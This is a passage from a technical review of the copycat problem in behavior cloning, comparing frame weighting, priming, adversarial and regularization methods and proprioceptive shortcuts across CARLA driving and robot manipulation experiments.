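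The researchers chose W and the temperature, like the cut-off, by running the resulting policies in the simulator.

### Driving with and without the car's speed

Wen and colleagues tested the step rule in CARLA's densest traffic. Each history policy received the current image and the six before it. They trained three policies per method and ran each one three times on 100 episodes.

The experiments compared APE weighting with the three other ways of choosing frames described earlier: Bayesian changepoints, rare actions and boosting. They also included DAgger, an interactive method in which the expert labels the situations the policy encounters. DAgger used 120,000 such labels, while the other methods used only the recordings.

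| Policy | Success with speed as an input (%) | Success without speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| History | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| History, APE weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| History, Bayesian changepoints | 28.7 | 20.0 |
| History, action frequency | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| History, boosting | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 |

With speed as an input, weighting raised the history policy's success rate by ten percentage points, which only matched the single-frame policy. Removing the earlier frames would have raised success as much, although the weighted policy had somewhat fewer collisions than the single-frame policy (43 against 48) and varied less between runs.

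Wen and colleagues suspected that policies had little need for history on the benchmark. Most of the training data came from light traffic, where the car's own speed may be the main thing missing from a single image, and the policies received that speed as a number. Results without the speed input supported this explanation. The single-frame policy drove at an average of 35 km/h, more than twice its earlier speed, and its success fell to 9.2%. The history policy could infer speed from earlier frames, and weighting improved it by a further 11 points.

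The original benchmark therefore can't show whether a method makes good use of history, because a policy without history performs equally well. Even when the speed input is removed, the test mostly measures how well a policy recovers the speed. The weighted policy reaches 36.8%, still below the 42.7% of a single-frame policy that is given the speed. Wen and colleagues recommend a benchmark with more congestion and less predictable traffic.

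The results for the three alternatives show that giving more weight to frames just because they are rare or difficult is not enough. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since the researchers chose the APE weights by reward, while the action-frequency weights follow a fixed formula.

They also built a toy simulator that closely resembles the traffic light example, with one car, a straight road and a light that changes at random intervals. The history policy succeeded in 95.1% of runs and the weighted policy in 97.8%. The difference is small, but weighting removed the failures in which the history policy stopped at an arbitrary place and never restarted.

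### Simulated robots

Wen and colleagues also trained policies for three MuJoCo robots from camera images. The history policies received two frames.

| Policy | Hopper reward | HalfCheetah reward | Walker2D reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 601 | 4 | 481 |
| History | 740 | 615 | 614 |
| History, step weights | 905 | 470 | 654 |
| History, softmax weights | 951 | 819 | 769 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,034 | 822 | 699 |

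Softmax weights improved the history policy on every robot, but step weights lowered its average reward on HalfCheetah. Reward varied widely between those HalfCheetah runs (470 ± 205), so the step rule may have worked in some and failed in others.

The gains were also large when the policies received joint positions instead of images. Weighting raised the reward from 293 to 641 on Hopper, from 820 to 1,023 on HalfCheetah and from 592 to 1,460 on Walker2D. The 2020 method that trains a policy to discard its previous action did better than weighting on Hopper and HalfCheetah but worse on Walker2D.

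### Do the weighted policies copy less?

Higher reward alone does not show that weighting reduced copying. Wen and colleagues also ran the rollout test, and the errors from that test give the following action predictability ratios.

| Task | History policy | Weighted history policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, with speed | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| CARLA, without speed | 2.16 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.67 | 1.09 |
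| Walker2D | 3.34 | 2.91 |

Weighting brought every ratio closer to 1, the expert's level. Less copying would produce this result, but training that emphasises sudden changes might also produce it by making a policy's actions more abrupt without making the policy more responsive to the scene. More abrupt actions are a weaker explanation for the result of the frozen-history test by Chuang and colleagues, in which weighting cut the share of changed decisions by almost half.

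The expert in CARLA is a set of rules, so Wen and colleagues could also compute what it would have done in the situations that each policy reached. Weighting reduced the policy's error in those situations from 0.11 to 0.07 with speed as an input, and from 0.40 to 0.16 without it. The weighted policies therefore matched the expert more closely while driving, as well as on the recordings.

### When weighting does harm

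Nearly equal weights have little effect, but weights that favor unpredictable frames too strongly make ordinary driving worse. Wen and colleagues found that with a very high W, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. Even at W = 5, the policy with speed as an input drove better overall, but its usual validation error rose slightly because it became less accurate on ordinary frames.

Small changes to W made little difference. Success in CARLA was 41.9% with W = 4, 43.4% with W = 5 and 41.3% with W = 6. These tests covered only values close to the chosen one, so they don't show how well that value would transfer to another dataset.

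Wrong labels are another risk, because they also have a high APE and so receive a high weight. The traffic light shows how this could do harm. Suppose that one of the 100 frames at the red light has the label "throttle" by mistake, and that all 100 images look alike. With equal weights, the policy with the lowest squared error outputs an average throttle of 0.01. The mislabelled frame and the one after it both have a high APE, so both get a weight of 5. The average becomes

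5 / (98 + 5 + 5) = 0.046.

A single bad label now has almost five times as much influence on what the car does at a red light.

The same calculation applies when the expert chooses freely among several good actions. The weight depends on the action the expert took, so the policy learns an average that is biased towards the surprising choices. If the policy's input fully determines the expert's action, there is only one action to learn and this bias disappears.

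### Priming with the latest frame

A year later, some of the same researchers tried a remedy that doesn't need APE. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, give the network a different shortcut that is easier to use than copying. A small "priming" network sees only the latest frame and makes a rough guess at the action:

ζ = g(oₜ).

The main network takes this guess and the full history and outputs the final action, f(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, ζ). Both networks are trained to match the expert's action, but the main network's loss doesn't alter the priming network. The guess can't contain a past action that the latest frame doesn't reveal, but the main network can still use the history to correct the guess.

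The guess adds no information, since the main network already has the latest frame. Wen and colleagues argue that it helps because neural networks tend to learn simple functions of their inputs early in training, and a good solution is a simpler function when the guess is one of those inputs.

In one example, a network was trained on points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x between 0 and 1, where 1.5x⁴ + 2x looks almost the same. Between 1 and 2, where the curves diverge, the network's error was 18.1 without a hint, 9.1 with x⁴ as an extra input and 0.24 with x⁵. The network given x⁴ had an error of only 0.26 relative to 1.5x⁴ + 2x, which shows that a poor choice of hint can lead training to the wrong solution.

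They compared priming and weighting in CARLA's dense traffic, without giving the policies the speed input. A timeout means the car ran out of time without a collision, often because it stopped and never restarted.

| Policy | Success (%) | Timeouts per 100 episodes | Collisions per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 13.1 | 11.1 | 76.4 |
| History | 34.1 | 36.1 | 30.2 |
| History, APE weighting | 41.9 | 24.8 | 33.9 |
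| History, priming | 49.3 | 12.0 | 39.4 |

Priming reduced timeouts almost to the single-frame policy's level. It also led to more collisions than ordinary history cloning, though cars that keep moving have more opportunities to crash. When Wen and colleagues gave the priming network the full history instead of the latest frame, success fell to 37.1%. Adding a second network is therefore not enough, because the benefit depends on restricting that network's input.

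Priming also outperformed weighting on simulated robots. On Ant, weighting barely changed the history policy's reward, from 2,922 to 2,930, while priming raised it to 4,798. On HalfCheetah, weighting raised the reward from 639 to 1,062 and priming raised it to 1,448. Weighting is simple to add to existing training code, but by 2022 it was no longer the most successful offline remedy on these tasks.

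### Weighting contacts and stage changes

Methods in several robotics papers from 2026 also give some frames more influence, but they are meant to correct an imbalance in the demonstrations, whether or not the policy copies its past actions. A robot arm spends most of a demonstration moving through free space, while a brief grasp or insertion determines whether the task succeeds.

#### Slow movements and visible changes

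*KEMO* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of important past frames to a vision-language-action model. It finds moments when the joints slow down and keeps those where the image differs enough from the last kept frame. The policy stores these frames, and training gives a weight of 8 to every frame within three steps of a stored one. Dividing the weighted loss by the sum of the weights keeps its overall scale from growing.

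The weighting was tested separately on a task in which a two-armed robot covers three blocks with cups and uncovers them in reverse order. The robot completed 3 of 12 trials without weighting and 9 of 12 with it. If weighting had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The result is promising, but it comes from one task and 12 trials per policy.

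It also provides little evidence about copying. A robot that slows down before a grasp often repeats nearly the same action, so many of the frames that Zeng and colleagues emphasise could have a low APE. At the traffic light, their motion score would be highest throughout the wait, so it would not single out the moment the light turns green.

#### Resampling critical segments

In *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study precise tasks such as inserting a pen cap or opening a lock. Their method, critical-segment resampling, gives more weight to frames in a window around each gripper change, contact, insertion or placement. They compare it with "deliberate" demonstrations, in which the operator slows down near contact, makes small corrections and sometimes recovers from a slight misalignment.

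On six physical tasks with 15 trials each, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 44.4% of trials. Resampling raised this to 48.9%, only four more successes in 90 trials, while deliberate demonstrations raised it to 56.7%. On the two hardest tasks, π0.5, another vision-language-action model, succeeded in 10.0% of trials with ordinary demonstrations, 20.0% with resampling and 36.7% with deliberate demonstrations.

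The two remedies gave the critical phase similar emphasis. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 22 alignment frames, which resampling made equivalent to 88, and deliberate demonstrations averaged 95. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining gap to the deliberate demonstrations' wider range of positions and recoveries, which reweighting recorded frames cannot add.

Their main policy receives only the current image and the instruction, so it can't reconstruct its past actions from earlier frames. If the small gain from resampling is real, it probably has little to do with copying.

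#### Changes in action

The score closest to APE is in *FrameSkip* by Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026). Its largest component is mostly the difference between the current action and the previous one, which is the error of a model that always repeats the previous action. Smaller components reflect changes in the image and progress through the task, and the score rises when the gripper opens or closes.

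After an initial period of training on all the data, Yu and colleagues train on five batches of the top 20% of frames for every batch from the full recordings, so a kept frame appears on average 26 times as often as a discarded one. The batches from the full recordings preserve some ordinary motion and reduce the risk of overfitting to the transitions. Average success on three simulated benchmarks rose from 66.50% to 76.15% with the same number of training steps. The result supports emphasising changes in action, but the experiment does not measure whether the policies copied less.

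#### Commands that the robot cannot carry out

*Beyond State-as-Action* (Li, Tao et al., 2026) gives more weight to frames where the robot's measured motion falls short of the operator's command, which happens when a plug meets resistance and the operator keeps pushing. The success rate rose from 60.0% to 94.3% on inserting a cable and from 33.3% to 73.3% on joining two connectors. It barely changed on handing over a package (80.0% to 83.3%), a task with less resistance to overcome.

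A steady push against resistance is easy to predict from past commands, so APE would give many of these frames a low score. The large gains therefore suggest that weighting can help for reasons unrelated to copying. One complication, which Li and colleagues point out, is that their method also increases the overall loss, because its weights are never below 1 and they do not rescale them.

Training can also emphasise critical moments without weighting any frames. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains π0.5 to also predict whether the robot is moving freely or handling an object, and the joint positions at the next gripper change. Average success on ten simulated tasks rose from 52.4% to 59.8%. Some of the benefit of emphasising critical moments may therefore come from teaching the policy about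 the structure of the task.

### A direct test on a copying policy

*Aero-VPA* is more informative about copying because it first shows that the policy copies its previous command. The policy flies a simulated drone through a forest and receives its last velocity command as an input. Replacing that command with one from another frame changed the output by a median of 0.85 m/s, compared with 0.01 m/s for replacing the image or the goal. The cloned policy failed all 60 missions.

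One round of DAgger raised success to 21.1%. The third round tested a version with keyframe weighting based on the 2021 method, and others that removed or randomly hid inputs. All of them did worse than the first round, with success rates between 11.1% and 15.6%. Each version was trained only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the policies, including the weighted one, clearly still copied the last command on expert frames.

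The inequality suggests a possible reason. In the expert's flights, the last command was typically within about 0.02 m/s of the next one. If the expert changes course through many small adjustments, copying the last command is slightly wrong on many frames and badly wrong on few, so giving more weight to any small set of frames may not give copying a high loss.

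## What happens when past-action information is removed from the policy's input?

Weighting changes how much each frame counts, but the policy can still reconstruct the expert's past actions from its input. The alternative is to leave the data unchanged and limit what the policy can learn about those actions. Engineers can hide the whole history or remove only the part that lets the policy copy the expert's past actions. Selective removal is meant to preserve other information in earlier frames that a driver needs, such as the car's speed.

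### Dropping the history at random

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy for the self-driving car company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving. The policy received a drawing of the road from above, with the car's recent positions shown as a trail of points. A network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows the car already slowing. In closed loop, the trail comes from the network's own driving, so the car would never start slowing and would never stop.

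They addressed this with past motion dropout. In 50% of the training examples, they deleted the trail and kept only the car's current position, so the network had to predict the expert's slowing from other information. The drawing still showed the traffic lights and the recent movements of other vehicles.

The finished policy behaved correctly in all 20 simulated scenarios, both with and without the stop sign drawn. But every version that Bansal and colleagues compared used dropout, so dropout's own contribution is unknown. The version with only dropout added handled stop signs and red lights but never recovered when it started off-centre near a curve.

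Dropout can still leave a policy dependent on the trail, which is always present at deployment. A network can learn to use the road when the trail is missing and extrapolate the trail when it is present, since both rules fit the training data. *Aero-VPA* found a similar problem in one version of its drone policy, trained with the last command and measured velocity hidden in half the frames. Swapping in another frame's last command still changed the policy's output by a median of 0.83 m/s, almost as much as for the plain clone.

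### Removing the previous action with an adversary

In their 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues split the history policy into an encoder E, which turns the observations into features eₜ, and a decoder F, which turns the features into an action. A third network D, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder thus maximises

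H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ),

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features are known.

This removes too much information. At the traffic light, the previous and next actions are the same on every frame but one, so removing all information about the previous action also removes almost all information about the next. The policy could then do little better than hold half throttle throughout, with a squared error of about 0.25.

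Wen and colleagues therefore also gave the adversary the correct next action. The encoder of this target-conditioned adversary maximises

H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ),

so it gains nothing by hiding what the next action already gives away. When the next action at the traffic light is "brake", the previous one was always "brake" too. When it is "throttle", the previous action was "throttle" on 99 frames and "brake" on one, the switch. The adversary's best guess on those 100 frames is 0.99, and its mean squared error over the whole recording is about 0.005. Knowing the light's colour doesn't help it, because the light is green on all 100. A feature that stores the previous action cuts its error to zero, so only the copying feature incurs a penalty.

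The full method adds an information bottleneck, which puts noise on the features and charges the encoder for each bit that it passes on:

min over E, F and max over D of: E[ℓ(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ · KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · E[ℓ(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)].

The outer E[·] is an average over the data, μₜ is the mean of the noisy features, and KL measures how far their distribution is from a standard normal. Ignoring the bottleneck, the copying policy at the traffic light has a total loss of 0.005. The policy that reads the light has a squared error of 0.01 on every frame and a total loss of 0.01 − 0.005α, so minimizing the loss selects this policy when α is above about 1.

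Wen and colleagues tested these variants on the six MuJoCo robots with hidden velocities. For the dropout baseline, they had to hide whole past observations because no single input in these tasks contains the previous action.

| Task | History policy | History dropout | Bottleneck only | Plain adversary and bottleneck | Target-conditioned adversary only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
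| Ant | 1,750 | 830 | 2,030 | 1,629 | 1,970 | 2,150 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 406 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,260 | 1,250 |
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 473 | 322 | 683 | 1,086 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 638 | 607 | 696 | 671 |
| Reacher | −64 | −80 | −70 | −55 | −57 | −54 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 283 | 962 | 1,310 | 929 | 1,296 |

Dropout lowered the reward on five of the six robots. The plain adversary fell below the history policy on Ant and HalfCheetah but matched the full method on Walker2d. The bottleneck, which has no information about which variable is the nuisance, produced most of the gain on Ant and all of it on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, every variant earned less than 15% of the expert's reward.

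Removing past-action information makes a policy look worse on recorded data. On Hopper, the history policy had a squared error of 0.89 × 10⁻³ on held-out expert actions and a reward of 293. The policy trained with the target-conditioned adversary and no bottleneck had about ten times the error, 9.48 × 10⁻³, but a higher reward, 683. The policy trained with the plain adversary and no bottleneck had an error of 14.62 × 10⁻³ and a reward between the other two policies' rewards.

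### Predicting the change in action

Wen and colleagues reported that they had not yet achieved a significant gain with image inputs. Chuang and colleagues designed their 2022 method for image inputs, and it limits past-action information through the network's structure instead of by training an adversary.

Their policy has two streams. A memory module receives the whole history and learns to predict the action residual, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. A policy module receives the current image and the memory module's internal features mₜ, and predicts the action. A stop-gradient layer between them keeps the policy module's loss from altering the memory module, which could otherwise start storing past actions again.

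The features should tell the policy about the next action what the previous action does not, so the quantity to maximise is I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). Once aₜ₋₁ is known, the next action and the residual determine each other, which gives

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. Predicting the residual well from mₜ lowers the second term, which raises the bound.

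In the traffic light example, the residual is 1 at the switch and 0 everywhere else. A feature that encodes "the light has just turned green" predicts it perfectly. So does a pair of features that store the light's colour and the previous action, and the objective does not rule out this pair. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action.

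They compared the methods in CARLA without the car's speed as an input, training three policies for each. The table counts successful episodes.

| Policy | Training town, regular traffic | Training town, dense traffic | New town, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | 37.6 | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| History | 67.1 | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| History dropout | 70.1 | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Target-conditioned adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 | 8.3 |
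| APE weighting | 74.4 | 41.9 | 16.3 |
| DAgger | 69.7 | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| Residual prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 | 25.7 |

Residual prediction did best in all three settings. The adversarial method did worse than plain history cloning, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of adversarial training on large image inputs.

Their ablations in dense traffic complicate the explanation. When the memory module was trained to predict the previous action, which it was supposed to leave out, the policy still completed 47.0 episodes. It completed 41.3 when the module was trained to predict the next action, and 45.0 when the stop-gradient layer was removed. All three variants beat the plain history policy's 34.1, so much of the gain seems to come from giving the current image its own stream. With only the memory features and no current image, the policy failed every episode.

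### Penalising the leak directly

Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, state the goal as a condition. The policy's action should be independent of the expert's previous action once the expert's current action is known:

aₜ(policy) ⊥ aₜ₋₁(expert) | aₜ(expert).

They prove that it is enough for the policy's features φₜ to satisfy the same condition. The 2020 adversary is also meant to achieve this, but its error gives only a lower bound on the leak. If the adversary is too weak to recover the previous action from the features, they look clean even though they still contain information about it.

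Their method, past-action leakage regularization, replaces the adversary with a statistic that they compute directly from each training batch:

loss = cloning loss + α · HSCIC(φₜ, aₜ₋₁ | aₜ).

For a given next action, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) measures the squared distance from the joint distribution of the features and the previous action to the one they would have if they were independent. With suitable kernels (functions that measure how similar two data points are), its average is zero exactly when the features and the previous action are independent given the next action. HSCIC requires no second network and no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

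The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are averages over five training runs. The rob
policies received two observations of joint positions, and the driving policy received features that a pretrained network extracted from three images.

| Task | History policy | APE weighting | Residual prediction | Target-conditioned adversary | Leakage regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.5 | 32.0 | 20.2 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
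| Walker2d | 53.0 | 50.0 | 15.8 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 74.1 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| Ant | 56.3 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| CARLA lane following | 52.5 | 66.6 | 25.3 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

Leakage regularization had the highest average here and in four further settings with longer histories, though two of those leads were within the margin of error. Residual prediction scored below plain cloning in all nine settings, although it had scored above it in dense traffic. Seo and colleagues attribute the low scores to the method's lack of a penalty on dependence between the policy's action and the expert's previous action. The set-ups also differ. Chuang and colleagues trained their image networks for the task and tested among other cars, while the lane-following policy used fixed image features.

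The figures for APE weighting need some caution because Seo and colleagues describe it as emphasising actions that are highly predictable from past actions, which is the opposite of the 2021 rule. This may be a wording error, but if their code matches the description, they tested a different method.

The method's weak point is choosing the weight α. On Walker2d, raising α from 0 to a million steadily reduced the measured leak, but the score peaked before the leak reached its minimum. Seo and colleagues chose α by running the policies and comparing their scores, but left open how to choose it from recordings alone.

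### When past actions carry real information

Removing past actions from the policy's input may also remove useful information, because a competent driver's past actions can reveal the driver's intent, the car's speed or the stage of the task.

Intent is the easiest case. If a driver has begun to pass an obstacle on the left, the next action is also "left", so the previous action adds no information beyond the next one. The target-conditioned adversary and leakage regularization therefore both leave the chosen side in the features, while the plain adversary removes it.

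Speed is a more difficult case because it is a proper reason to brake harder but also carries information about the previous action. If two cars are braking equally hard now but one was accelerating a moment ago, their speeds help to tell them apart, so a feature that stores speed is penalized. The encoder can avoid the penalty by using speed to work out the expert's next action and passing on only the result, because a feature equal to that action meets the independence condition exactly.

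That escape works only if the history determines the next action, which Seo and colleagues assume. If the expert also reacts to something unrecorded, the best prediction of the next action may have to rely on the previous one, and the penalty then makes the prediction worse. Residual prediction keeps all the information in the current image, but a single image doesn't show speed. Dropout removes the speed information from half the training examples but keeps it in the other half and throughout deployment. Bansal and colleagues show an example in which their network, without this information, spread its prediction over a wide range of speeds.

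The stage of a task can depend on events much further back. In one simulated task from *BPP*, a robot must put two lemons into a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon disappears from view once it is in the bowl, so only the history shows how many are inside. The selective methods target the previous action, so in principle they could preserve the count. The experiments described above cannot confirm this because their policies received only two to seven frames.

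Recent policies use information about past actions. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives a vision-language-action model a video of what it has done so far. Masking one completed pick-and-place event in the video lowered the model's inferred count of completed events by one.

*MOON* (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of clearing a policy's visual history in navigation, where the policy follows written directions through a simulator. It restarted policies from the same position with and without that history. At 915 points where a policy had just left the route, clearing the history raised success from 13.7% to 28.6%. At 1,465 points on the route, clearing it lowered success from 76.0% to 48.3%. Deleting only the frames recorded after the policy left the route did not restore its ability to recover, so those frames alone did not explain the failure. Clearing the history removes everything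 the policy has seen, not just its past actions, but the results show why a fixed rule for discarding history is likely to be wrong some of the time.

### Is removal still practised?

Removing the history entirely is standard practice. *HAMLET* (2025) notes that vision-language-action models typically act on the current observation alone, and *BPP* says longer inputs are rare in robot imitation learning because they often do harm. Without the history, a policy has little opportunity to copy past actions unless the current observation reveals the last one.

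The selective methods have had less influence on current robot policies. *HAMLET* criticises the 2020 adversary and leakage regularization for relying on simple network architectures that may not generalise. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, list history dropout and leakage regularization as the known remedies for driving. They object that researchers usually test them on the original data, where future actions depend heavily on past ones. They combine imitation and reinforcement learning instead.

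*BPP* argues that changing the training loss cannot make up for histories missing from the demonstrations. Its policy sees a few frames selected by a vision-language model instead of the full history. Because the selection takes time, the policy also masks the most recent history. As a side effect, it loses the neighbouring frames from which the previous action is easiest to recover.

*Aero-VPA*, from November 2026, is the newest direct test of removal. Once the last command was removed from its input, the plain clone copied measured velocity. Its held-out error was still only 0.04 m/s, but swapping in another frame's velocity changed its output by 1.17 m/s. A later version, which was trained on three rounds of DAgger data and received neither the last command nor measured velocity, stopped copying. Swapping its image or goal changed its output by more than 0.4 m/s, while the same swaps had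 barely affected the plain clone.

But the later version also fitted the expert poorly, with a median error of 0.31 m/s. It completed 13.3% of 180 missions, compared with 21.1% for the policy from the first DAgger round, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The removal was also incomplete, because a separate network that forecasts the next camera features still received the last command and passed some of that information to the policy.

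Other recent work tries to make policies use more of their past, as past-token prediction does. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) adds a memory of past actions to an already trained policy, to help it distinguish moments that look the same but call for different actions. *SmoLSTM* (2026) reverses the 2018 dropout. During training, it hides the whole current observation with 15% probability at each control step, so that the policy has to act from memory. Without this, it argues, a policy can lower its training loss fastest by responding to the current frame, so it learns not to use its memory.

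## When is a robot's own joint and gripper state a shortcut?

Even without any history, a policy can get a strong hint about its next action from the robot's own state, or proprioception, which most robot policies take as input along with camera images. These few readings have almost no noise and change smoothly, so a network can learn how they relate to the action long before it learns to find a cup in an image. When a reach begins, however, the robot's state contains no information about where the cup is. Driving planners that use only the vehicle's own motion raise the same concern.

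That changes during a demonstration, because the operator steers towards the cup. Halfway through the reach, the gripper's position is a good clue to the cup's position. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how much policies rely on this clue. The policies learned two simulated manipulation tasks from exact readings of the robot's state and noisy readings of the object's position. A policy that weighs the two sources by their reliability should respond to the object reading with weight

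α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the noise, and V is the variance of the policy's error when it infers the object's position from the robot's state alone.

Diffusion policies trained on a nut-assembly task with 12 mm of noise in the object reading responded to that reading only 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise. This implies that they could infer the object's position from the robot's state with an error of about 6.5 mm, since 6.5² / (6.5² + 12²) = 0.23. A linear model fitted to the same demonstrations had an error of about 30 mm, which would have implied a response of 86%. A simple analysis of the dataset would have greatly underestimated how much these policies could learn about the object from the robot's state.

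The gripper's position stops being independent evidence when the policy controls the arm, because the gripper is wherever the policy has sent it. Copied past actions have the same problem. Malili added a constant offset to the object reading and measured how far the robot's aim moved. In all 15 policies that passed the study's preset checks, the aim moved further than predicted from α, and in eight of them it shifted by the full offset. These policies received object coordinates instead of images, so the size of the effect may differ in policies that use cameras.

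### Ten steps from another policy

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, compared policies that received only images with policies that also received state (the gripper's pose and opening). They report that the policies with state did 15.8% worse. On their eight main simulated tasks, average success was 72.6% with images alone and 62.8% with state added. On six physical tasks, the image-only policies succeeded in 76 of 120 trials and the policies with state in 52 of 120. The gripper always started in the same place, while the object's position varied.

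To find out when the state hurt performance, they combined the two policies on a simulated task in which the robot picks up a part and fits it onto a base. The image-only policy controlled the robot except during one ten-step window, when the policy with state chose the actions from the same observations. The switch made little difference while the robot was moving steadily forward, but it noticeably lowered success when the robot had to locate the base or fit the part.

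The splicing covers only one task. The windows where it is harmful are also the ones that need the most precision, so any weaker policy might cause most of its harm there. Splicing in a weaker image-only policy would be a useful control.

Lu and colleagues attribute the result to the way the two inputs compete during training. Their network processes images and state in separate branches, then combines the results to predict an action. With a squared-error loss, the image branch's training signal is proportional to the remaining error, â − a. If the state already predicts most of the action, the image branch has little error left to learn from. When a gripper closes, for example, only a few pixels change, while its measured opening falls from 1 to 0.

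If this account is right, the image features of a policy trained with state should be poorly trained, and Lu and colleagues found this in a further experiment. They froze the image branch of such a policy and trained a new output network on its features alone. The resulting policy succeeded in 61% of runs on the assembly task, and in 45% when the objects were outside their training positions. When the image branch came from a policy trained using the remedy described next, the success rates were 74% and 69%.

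### Slowing down the state branch

The remedy, gradient adjustment with phase-guidance (GAP), makes the state branch learn more slowly around changes of motion. It first divides each demonstration into phases of steady motion. Let Δp be a change in the gripper's position and Δθ a change in its orientation. The cost of a phase is

−Σ [cos(Δp_phase, Δp_step) + cos(Δθ_phase, Δθ_step)],

where the sum runs over the steps in the phase, and each cosine compares the direction of one step with the direction of the phase as a whole. A small third term compares whether the gripper is opening or closing. A changepoint algorithm then looks for the cuts that give the lowest total cost.

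Suppose the gripper moves right for ten steps and then down for ten, without rotating. If the whole motion is one phase, its overall direction is diagonal, at 45° to every step, so the position part of the cost is −20 × cos 45° ≈ −14.1. Splitting the motion at the corner lines up every step with its phase's direction and lowers the cost to −20. Splitting after every step would also give −20, so an implementation needs some limit on the number of phases.

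A real transition is gradual, so a small recurrent network then takes the changes in state as input and estimates the probability ρ that each step belongs to a transition.

These transitions differ from frames with high APE, where past actions fail to predict the next one. As with the Bayesian changepoint method, the gripper closing predictably can count as a transition even though its APE is low. When an arm suddenly halves its speed without turning, APE is high, but the change does not count as a transition by this measure.

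GAP leaves the weight of each frame in the loss unchanged. For the first 50 of 100 passes through the data, it instead shrinks the updates to the state branch's parameters ω:

ω ← ω − λ(1 − ρ) · η∇L,

where η is the learning rate, ∇L the gradient of the cloning loss and λ = 0.3. With ρ = 0, the state branch takes 30% of its normal step, and with ρ = 0.9 it takes 3%. The image branch learns at its normal rate.

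| Policy | Eight simulated tasks (%) | Pushing an object behind a wall (%) | Six physical tasks (successes in 120 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 72.6 | 63.2 | 76 |
| Images and state | 62.8 | 54.4 | 52 |
| Images and state, with state masked at random | 73.3 | 79.2 | 70 |
| Images and state, with GAP | 80.7 | 73.6 | 99 |

With GAP, the policies did better with state than without it, so the state readings did contain useful information. In the wall task, one of the eight, the wall hides the target from the cameras, but the target is always in the same place, so a policy can legitimately use the gripper's position to find it.

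GAP also improved the performance of Octo, a pretrained vision-language-action model. Across four simulated tasks, fine-tuned Octo succeeded in an average of 83% of runs with images alone, 73% with state added, and 90% with state and GAP.

It is less clear how much the timing of the adjustment matters. The published GAP algorithm averages ρ over each batch of 128 training examples. This average changes little between batches, so part of the benefit may come from slowing the state branch throughout training. On the other hand, when Lu and colleagues replaced their phase detection with a clustering method, success on the assembly task fell from 96% to 81%. Training the state branch at a constant, lower learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

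Success on the assembly task also depended on λ, reaching 94% with λ = 0.3 but only 77% with 0.1 and 70% with 0.8. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.1 to too little damping, but in their formula a smaller λ means more damping.

### Carrying on after a failed grasp

State can also mislead a policy about how much of a task it has completed. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls one such failure "false completion", in which the robot carries on or stops as if a step had succeeded, although the cameras show that it failed.

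In one experiment, a physical robot running the vision-language-action model π0 had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. In 50 trials, the gripper was made to close too early, near the cup but not around it. The robot's state then resembled its state after a successful grasp, while the images showed the cup still standing where it had been. The robot continued to the goal in 46 trials and went back for the cup in four. With the state input set to zero, it continued to the goal in only 17.

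Without state, however, success on the normal task fell from 70% to 40%. The readings that hid the failed grasp also helped the robot in ordinary runs. If the policy had not been trained with zeros in place of state, the unfamiliar input may also have caused some of the drop.

Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of eight tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. In five, the simulator forces the gripper open after a grasp so that the object falls. In two, the target swaps places with a similar object, and in the last, both the object and its destination move. π0 succeeded in 36% of runs, while their own system, *ReViP*, succeeded in 59%, or 62% with a larger helper model.

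*ReViP* keeps the state input and adds a separate vision-language model that describes the current stage of the task from the images, for instance that the robot is not holding the cream cheese. The policy uses this description to strengthen or weaken its visual features. The gain shows that the extra visual information helps, but it doesn't measure how much of π0's failure came from the state. In the drop tasks, the gripper reading also changes when the object falls, so a policy that carries on is ignoring part of its state as well as the images.

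### Moving the table

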